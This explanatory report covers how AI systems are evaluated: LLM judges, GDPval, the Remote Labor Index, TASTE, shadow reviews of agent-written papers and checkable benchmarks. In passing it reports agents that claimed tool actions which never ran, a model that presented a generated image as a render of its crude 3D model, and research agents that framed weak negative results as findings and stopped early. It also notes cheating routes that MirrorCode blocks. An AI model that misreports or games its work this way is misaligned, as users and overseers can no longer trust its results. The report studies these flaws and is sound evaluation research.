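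When grading agents, AI judges also give credit for work that the agent described but did not do. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second model to audit suspicious passing grades and found 143 that the record of the run did not support. In some, the agent had written text that looked like a command to a tool, but no tool had run.

Other judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared its AI judge with people. People accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. It often rejected answers that were accurate but less specific than the official one.

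The same judge may be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human verdicts on whether an agent's output met a single criterion. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, and more lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient about coding and strict about the facts and format of reports.

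One criterion in this collection is whether an assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. In a condensed example, a user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses but quotes the hidden instruction not to share it. The judge passed the assistant because it had protected the key, even though quoting the instruction violated the criterion.

Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding sessions, which were about seven times as long. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. But the team had removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Judges also did worse when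 they checked several criteria at once. With four or five per request, every model tested lost accuracy on coding sessions, often by more than 10 points.

The choice of judge can also affect scores for research replications. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on replicating studies in the social and behavioural sciences. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored the same extracts from the agents' work, the correlation between their scores was only 0.403.

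### Judges that cannot do the task

A judge is likely to accept a mistake in another model's work if it would make the same mistake itself. This is a growing problem for evaluations of the strongest models, since no stronger model is available to judge them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, statistical correction can at most halve the number of answers that experts need to grade.

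One remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, so that it can compare two texts without solving the problem itself. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But a judge that relies entirely on a reference will reject correct answers that the reference leaves out, as happened with CORE-Bench's answer key.

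Finer criteria also make the judge's job easier. A judge may be able to check that the code divides a scale into 32 steps, as one PaperBench criterion requires, even if it cannot assess whether the whole replication is sound. The rubric's writers then have to make the harder judgments, and a judge that follows the rubric closely will still miss any fault they did not foresee. Starace and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 could not write reliable rubrics on their own. The researchers expect better judges to need less detailed rubrics. In a preliminary trial on one submission, they merged the finest criteria into larger ones, which cut the cost of grading to a tenth and made the judge only slightly less accurate.

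Evaluators can also combine the verdicts of several judges, which works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

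where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel judged 72.0% of the items correctly, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. But an evaluator can't know which judge is best without human verdicts, and on the first set the panel did beat its members' average of 67.5%. Some of the errors the models share may also be defensible readings of sentences that people disagree about.

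Panels of AI judges have done better at marking German law exams. *GPBam* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best model in the panel, measured on a version of kappa, when the judges had the full grading context.

Peng and colleagues also found that three leading judges made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports. But their errors were still far from independent. If overlap means the share of errors made by at least one of two judges that both make, two judges that are each wrong on 7% of criteria would both be wrong on about 1.9%, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In the same study, nearly all of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge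 makes every time.

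## Professional work compared by experts: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

A grader can at least compare a replication with the published results, but a legal memo, slide deck or product design has no single correct version. Two good lawyers advising the same client might stress different risks, and both memos could be excellent. A grader can check some facts, such as whether a cited case exists, but much of a memo's value depends on what it puts first, what it leaves out and whether the client can act on it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both have people compare the model's work with a professional's finished work instead of an answer key.

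### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including software developers, film editors and social workers. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and 220 of these tasks are public. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a deliverable that a practitioner produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. The model gets the customer's request and a price list, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

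Another practitioner from the same occupation then sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables without knowing which one a person made. For each model, OpenAI collected three deliverables per task and had three experts grade each one, for a total of nine comparisons per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues report an average working time of about seven hours per task, based on practitioners' own estimates, which other practitioners checked. For the public tasks, the median is five hours and the longest is 100. Grading took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86, which is 24% of the $361 cost of doing the task and far above the 5% that *benchmarking real work* recommends. At this rate, the 1,980 comparisons for a single model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The true figures may be lower, because the 109 minutes covers only the first time an expert graded a task,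 and later gradings of the same task are probably faster.

### How often experts agree

OpenAI also built a cheaper automated grader on GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with the experts'. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

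A grader that rated every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and 60% if the experts rated a fifth of the comparisons as ties, so a gap of 5 points is larger than it sounds.

The experts' disagreements also limit how often any grader can agree with them, because it can't match two experts who gave opposite verdicts. That limit depends on why they disagree. Suppose, ignoring ties, that experts are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%, perhaps because those are matters of taste. Two experts then agree 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%). The best possible grader also agrees with an expert 71% of the time, because it can match only half the experts on each evenly split comparison.

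Suppose instead that every comparison has a right answer, which each expert independently finds 82% of the time. Two experts are both right on about 67% of comparisons and both wrong on about 3%, so they again agree about 71% of the time. But a grader that was always right would agree with an expert 82% of the time. The automated grader was therefore between 5 and 16 points below the best possible score. A larger panel of experts could narrow that range, but three per deliverable can't, because all three would be unanimous about 56% of the time in both cases.

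The automated grader agreed less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models than on that of other models, which fits the known tendency of model judges to favour text like their own. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

### What a win rate of 50% means

In the first results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as at least as good as the human ones. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% and GPT-5.2 71%, the latest expert-graded scores available. GPT-5.2's 71% consists of 50% wins and 21% ties, so it lost 29% of its comparisons. A win rate is hard to interpret without the tie rate, because a model with 50% wins and no ties would have lost half of its comparisons.

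If experts prefer the model's deliverable as often as the human's, that is good evidence that the model's work on such tasks can compete with an experienced practitioner's. It doesn't show that the model could do half of anyone's job, or that it is as safe to rely on as the practitioner, because the experts record which deliverable is better but not by how much. A model that was slightly better on half of the tasks and dangerously wrong on the rest would also score 50%.

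Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% in the latter category, which covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so if it lost the other 61%, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that were catastrophic. The study doesn't report such ratings for the human deliverables, so it is unclear whether the practitioners made fewer serious mistakes.

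A win rate also combines accuracy with appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results largely because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, against 45% to 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Some of that difference may come from the occupations, since different jobs use different types of file. But GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI told it to check its work more thoroughly, mainly by looking at how its files would appear on a page. Clients do care about layout, but someone who mainly wants to know whether a spreadsheet's figures are right can't learn that from the win rate.

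The highest score a model could achieve is also uncertain. If each expert picks the wrong deliverable 18% of the time, a model that did better work on every task would win only 82% of its comparisons, so 74% could be close to the maximum. But experts can't be that unreliable on every comparison, because GPT-4o would then have won at least 18%, and it won only 12.5%. Experts agree more when one deliverable is obviously worse.

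### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describes 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Each includes a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. One of the longest public examples, which took 60 hours, required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

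The team first tried grading with a detailed rubric for each project. This often failed for design work, where a deliverable could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional. Evaluators therefore judge each AI deliverable as a whole. They accept it if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version and a reasonable client would take it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has a small flaw, evaluators forgive a similar flaw in the AI's. Three evaluators judge each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the majority accepts the AI's deliverable. Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which version is the professional's.

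The best agent in the first results, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% in GDPval, but they rejected nearly every project. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators had to say which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable, or call them equal, agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with 33% by chance.

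The team's own checks provide better evidence. The team reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of its researchers regraded 50 random cases and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample this small, however, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5.8%, in which case a measured automation rate of 2.5% would really be about 8%.

By July 2026, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Fable 5 achieved this rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of the rise. Many early agents had a default limit of one hour, and a deliverable cost $2.34 on average to produce. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $50 or $150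 per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft.

### Opposite impressions of the same model

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by practitioners | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human working time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | Expert prefers it or calls a tie | As good as the professional's, and a client would accept it |
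| Average time per grading | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Score of GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

A reader might conclude from the GDPval score alone that GPT-5.2 could do most office work, or from the Remote Labor Index score alone that it could do almost no paid work.

The longer projects are probably not the main explanation. GDPval win rates do fall as tasks get longer, but within the Remote Labor Index, the newer models did no worse on projects that took people longer. For that reason, the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from the index. The models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

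The standard of success probably doesn't explain most of the gap either. On GDPval's tasks, being usable was a much lower bar than being preferred. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, but only about 18% of its work was unfit for use. GDPval scores might therefore rise if work were graded on whether a client would accept it. The most likely cause of the gap is the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio projects, which models handle less well than text. It also excludes most content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Grading the same deliverables by both standards would show how much each factor matters, but nobody has done this.

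Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, show more directly how much the grading standard can matter, because work can earn two thirds of the points on a rubric and still be unacceptable to an employer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on the rubrics. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

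### Recognisable styles and quick reviews

A comparison is blind only if the grader can't guess who did the work. OpenAI removed models' names from GDPval's file names but left the style and content unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares. Graders who recognise a model may score its work higher or lower depending on their opinion of AI. Asking graders to guess the source of each deliverable would show how often this could happen, but the study reports no such test.

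Reviewers may also miss faults because they don't look closely enough. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment, with a suggested maximum of 20, and could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. That was reasonable for the early agents, because about 18% of their deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A reviewer can reject a project after finding one such flaw, but has to check everything to accept it properly. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer, and reviewers to agree less, as the obvious flaws disappear.

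One project requires a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to notice.

The Center for AI Safety tried to save evaluators' time with an AI judge that opens the files in real applications. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tested it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The adjustment presumably stopped working because the newer models' work had fewer of the obvious faults that the judge could detect.

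This matters for reading current GDPval results because the newest models have scores only on a version that Artificial Analysis runs. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 sixth with 1,830. These are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with each other, and on the usual scale a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. Each rating is uncertain by about 26 points, so the order of these two is in doubt. When Brand and Burnham described the method in February, an AI model was the judge and the comparison included no human deliverables, so ratings of that kind can't show whether any model matches a professional.

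### One request and one delivery

In ordinary work, a client answers questions and comments on drafts. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead give the model one request and grade whatever it delivers, and the Remote Labor Index tells agents not to ask questions. A logo that needs one small change therefore counts the same as an empty file, which makes models look worse than they would with a client who replied.

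Other parts of the format make models look better. Before a task enters either benchmark, people have gathered the necessary files and written down what the client wants. Graders considered 89% of GDPval's public tasks well specified. To test how much this detail helps, OpenAI cut the requests in an earlier version of those tasks to an average of 42% of their original length, removing information such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring.

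Tasks can also get easier over time, even when their wording stays the same. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model given the task today can look up what happened, which the practitioner who wrote the human version could not do.

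## Research ideas and plans on which experts disagree

GDPval's graders can open a finished spreadsheet and check its figures, but someone reviewing a research proposal has to judge work that nobody has done yet. The goal may be vague, and it may take years to learn whether the project was worth doing. Good researchers often disagree about the same proposal, so their opinions are an unreliable standard for grading.

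### How researchers labelled the proposals in TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of the benchmark's 92 pairs. The team estimates that other researchers would do so in 77%.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of the proposals. The team started with 93 human proposals for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic and had the model work out what questions might have led to them. One question was what research would help when a product's defences do well on known attacks but new attacks still get through. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. After several rounds of filtering, the team kept three proposals for each of 45 questions.

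Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged these 135 proposals. Four researchers read each one, scored it from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time, but agreement on judgments made with strong confidence had risen from 59% to 68%. The team built the benchmark from these confident judgments. It kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart, and it used that researcher's preference as the label. It also limited each proposal to ten pairs,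 because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs.

The 77% estimate of human agreement comes from comparing the labels with the scores of researchers outside the discussion pair. Often no single person had scored both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for the first with another's for the second. The team thinks this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently. But the estimate could also be too high, because the team had seen that its filters raised agreement on the same judgments.

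The team recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. About 37% were problems that more time or clearer writing might fix. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. The rest of the 37% came from confusing text or uncertainty about how closely a proposal answered its question. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which experiments could eventually settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle.

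Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, which makes the misreadings easy to understand. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### What a score on 92 pairs can show

A model that guessed on every pair would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of such models would score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 is at the top of the range expected from guessing. A single guessing model would score at least that high about 4% of the time. But the team tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been about a 50% chance that at least one reached 60%.

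The 92 pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, a model guessing at random would typically score between 36% and 64%.

Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. However, Fable 5 scored only 46% without the written guidance the researchers had received. When the team added examples of researchers' judgments to the guidance, Kimi K3 reached 66% and Claude Opus 5 fell to 41%. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, so a higher score with examples may not mean better judgment of research.

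The human figure is uncertain too. It covers 85 pairs, which gives a range of about 68% to 86%.

As with GDPval's experts, noisy labels would lower even a perfect judge's score. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers judge independently, 77% agreement means that each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A judge that was always right would score 87%, and a model that scores 60% would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, the true gap between researchers and the best model is 23 points, which label noise shrinks to 17. Noise alone can't have created the gap, because the other researchers were scored against the same labels.

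The researchers' opinions may not be independent, though, because all ten came from two organisations in the same field. They may share expectations that turn out to be wrong, and a model with different expectations would lose points even where it was right.

The filtering may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 helped grade proposals as the team cut them from 80 per question to three, so the filtering removed many that an AI judge could recognise as weak. The remaining proposals are more likely to differ in ways that AI judges miss. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem because its organisers kept only questions that models failed.

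### Scores near and below chance

All 18 models other than Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing can produce. The lowest score, about 41%, is roughly the lowest you would expect among 19 models guessing at random. A model can score near 50% because it cannot tell which proposal is better, or because it judges some pairs well and consistently gets others wrong.

A score well below chance is harder to explain by ignorance, since only about one guesser in 40 would score under 40%. Unless the model was unlucky, it must be following some rule that conflicts with the labels. Suppose a model prefers the proposal that answers its question more literally, and in 30 of the 92 pairs the researcher preferred the other one. If the model guesses on the remaining 62 pairs, it will score about 34%. Reversing its choices would raise the score to about 66%, so those choices do contain information about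 the researchers' preferences.

Baig and colleagues found a bias of this kind in the models they tested. The written guidance tells judges not to focus on how well a proposal answers its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the models judged about three more of them correctly.

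Having better judgment than the researchers could make a model score below chance only if more than half of the labels were wrong. A perfect judge would score 87% if 87% of the labels were correct, and would still score above 50% if the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance.

### Judging ideas by later events

Evaluators can avoid some of the disagreement by comparing a model's judgment with what happened later. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which of two papers will collect citations faster. Frontier models did quite badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations are a flawed measure. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or because other researchers use its dataset.

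*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals, more than 90,000 in all, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

A good idea that nobody else had gets no credit in this comparison, so the team also had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected success, and those whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that the researchers overlooked. This second comparison is still demanding, because the papers come from projects that worked well enough to be published.

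A more direct method is to run the proposed experiments. *rTaste* (2026) asks agents to propose experiments based on a recent paper and forecast the results, then compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The agents' forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiments they chose were better than the ones they had written first. Experiments quick enough for this test are probably also the ones whose value is easiest to judge, so the method is less informative about projects that take a year.

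### Research graded by people who had already done it

An evaluator can also give an agent a research question and grade the resulting paper, instead of asking models to judge proposals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

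Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit and full access to the web. The findings were unpublished, so the agents could not look them up. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were likely to notice shortcuts that an ordinary reviewer would miss. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers.

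| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper | Reviewers' main comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Poor choice of data and experiments; conclusions didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense writing; hard to tell what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Limited interest; weak case for improving on earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Some new data and methods, mostly built on earlier work |
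| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | Clear rejection |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | |

The agents began with ideas close to those of the original researchers, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. They presented these negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

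The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But several of the faults don't depend on taste. Anyone can check that a paper exceeds the conference's length limit, as both did, or that its dataset is too small to support a negative result. AI reviewers also assessed the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case, the models were better at recognising weak research than at improving it.

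A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool on one of the questions produced nearly all the same faults. But the study covers only two questions and has no human baseline. A capable researcher who was new to the topic and had only six days might also write a paper that NeurIPS would reject, though they would probably not stop early with half the budget unspent.

Sending AI papers to a conference for blind review would remove the reviewers' bias, but conference decisions are very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, these figures give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If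 a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Shadow evaluations take experts days to grade, which is why there were only two. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to run more of them regularly to measure how quickly agents overcome their current limitations.

### METR's judgment tasks

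The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Press accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none useful.

Even if METR's staff had scored 20 designs and found none useful, the models' true success rate could still be as high as 14%. It would also help to know how often the same staff find a colleague's first proposal useful. An organisation that has worked on evaluations for years will already have considered many of the obvious ideas, so a design that would be useful elsewhere may add nothing there.

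In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included a test of conceptual reasoning, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. That dataset relies on expert ratings because there is no other way to establish how good the arguments are. Arguments are easier to grade than research plans in one respect, because a reader can find a faulty step without waiting for an experiment. But experts can still disagree about whether a premise is plausible, and when a model's ratings differ from theirs, the ratings may be wrong or may just reflect a different philosophical view.

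### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

These tests are small and expensive, and most benchmark designers avoid such tasks altogether. *Benchmarking real work* predicts that this omission will lead to overstated results, which could happen even if every task in a benchmark were fair and every grade correct.

Suppose that 30% of the tasks in a job are vague, and that a model succeeds at 80% of the clear tasks and 20% of the vague ones. Its success rate across the whole job is 62%. A benchmark in which only 5% of the tasks are vague would give it 77%. The difference is much larger for a project that needs every part to succeed. With five clear tasks and two vague ones, the model's chance of finishing is 0.8⁵ × 0.2², or about 1%. Someone who applied the benchmark's 77% to all seven tasks would predict 16%. (The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the model never goes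 back to repair a failure.)

The same omission can affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately worked on. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

One objection to the argument is that models may only appear worse at vague tasks. If graders wrongly reject 30% of good work on vague tasks but make no other errors, a model that succeeds at 80% of both vague and clear tasks will score 56% on the vague ones and 80% on the clear ones. Adding more vague tasks would then make the benchmark less accurate.

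This objection applies most strongly to TASTE, because its labels come from people who initially agreed barely more often than chance. Its filters removed much of the noise, and the remaining gap between models and researchers is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

The shadow evaluations come closest to testing the argument, because they compare clear and vague work within the same project. The agents completed the engineering, which resembles what most benchmarks test, but failed at choosing evidence, abandoning a bad approach and recognising when the question was answered. We would expect this if benchmarks leave out the work that models do worst. But two projects can't show how large the overstatement is. To measure it, evaluators would need to know how much of ordinary research is vague, and how often people succeed at the vague parts in the same time.

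Models may be improving at such work even though their scores are low today. They made steady partial progress on the research-reproduction task in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which warns that ability at research ideas may build up unnoticed in the same way and then seem to appear suddenly. TASTE could easily miss the early stages. If a model's true rate of agreement with the labels rose from 50% to 60%, a test with 92 independent pairs would put it clearly above chance only about half the time. Nearly 200 pairs would raise that to 80%. A test of that size is practical, because the researchers spent only about 90 hours in total scoring and discussing the proposals.

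## Ways to build harder tests that can still be scored

For years, most tests of AI reasoning had four features: the tasks contained only text, human experts could do them in a few hours, the experts did better than AI, and the answers were easy to grade. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called this combination obsolete and advised test designers to give up at least one of the four. Later results support this assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and describes this as the most the test can measure.

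The easiest option is to use tasks that involve more than text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, while people seem to need well under half an hour for the whole task. One person can build such a test in a week, but it may not stay difficult for long. Epoch AI suggested that the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games arguably belongs in this category, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A model may also fail because it misreads a photograph, so a low score doesn't necessarily show weak reasoning.

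The other ways to make a test harder have bigger drawbacks. Longer tasks need more computing and more expensive human baselines. Work that is hard to grade takes up experts' time, and the experts may disagree. If a task is beyond human experts, the designer has no reference solution or human score to compare against, and may not know whether the task is possible.

### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

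FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, doesn't rely on experts being better at the task than the AI being tested. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each solution is usually a precisely defined object that is very hard to find but that a program, called a verifier, can check.

One problem requires a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly check a proposed table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But the number of ways to fill in the table has more than 134,000 digits, which is far too many to try.

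According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution in August and credited three people and Claude, the company's model. Epoch AI provisionally counts the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier, it had credited humans with solving a different problem because one of the solvers said nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. The verifier can confirm that a matrix is right but not who found it, so measuring AI's ability still depends on people's accounts of how they worked.

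The verifiers also need checking. Epoch AI had expanded the collection to 50 problems by the end of July, but had removed two others because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough for the verifier exists. A model's failure on an open problem is therefore hard to interpret. A problem's importance is also a matter of judgment. The first AI solution was to a conjecture that two mathematicians had published in 2019 and been unable to settle, according to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI had rated the problem moderately interesting, and apparently later dropped it from the collection as not notable enough.

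This design shifts much of the expense from grading to preparation. According to 3Blue1Brown, which carries an invitation to propose problems, contributors' pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is. The design also leaves out most of mathematics, since new results are usually proofs written in ordinary language, and it doesn't test whether a model can find a question worth asking. Once a solution is public, later models may have seen it in training. A reader of the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) proposes giving each new batch of problems to several models at once, which would at least allow a fair comparison.

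### Programs with an exact specification

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses long tasks that can still be graded exactly. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a file is empty, the agent can run the program on an empty file to find out.

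The grader runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of inputs and passes it only if every output is identical to the original's. To prevent cheating, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. It also removes the original program before grading, so the new one can't secretly call it. Unlike the SWE-bench tests that required a particular function name, these tests let the agent organise the code in any way.

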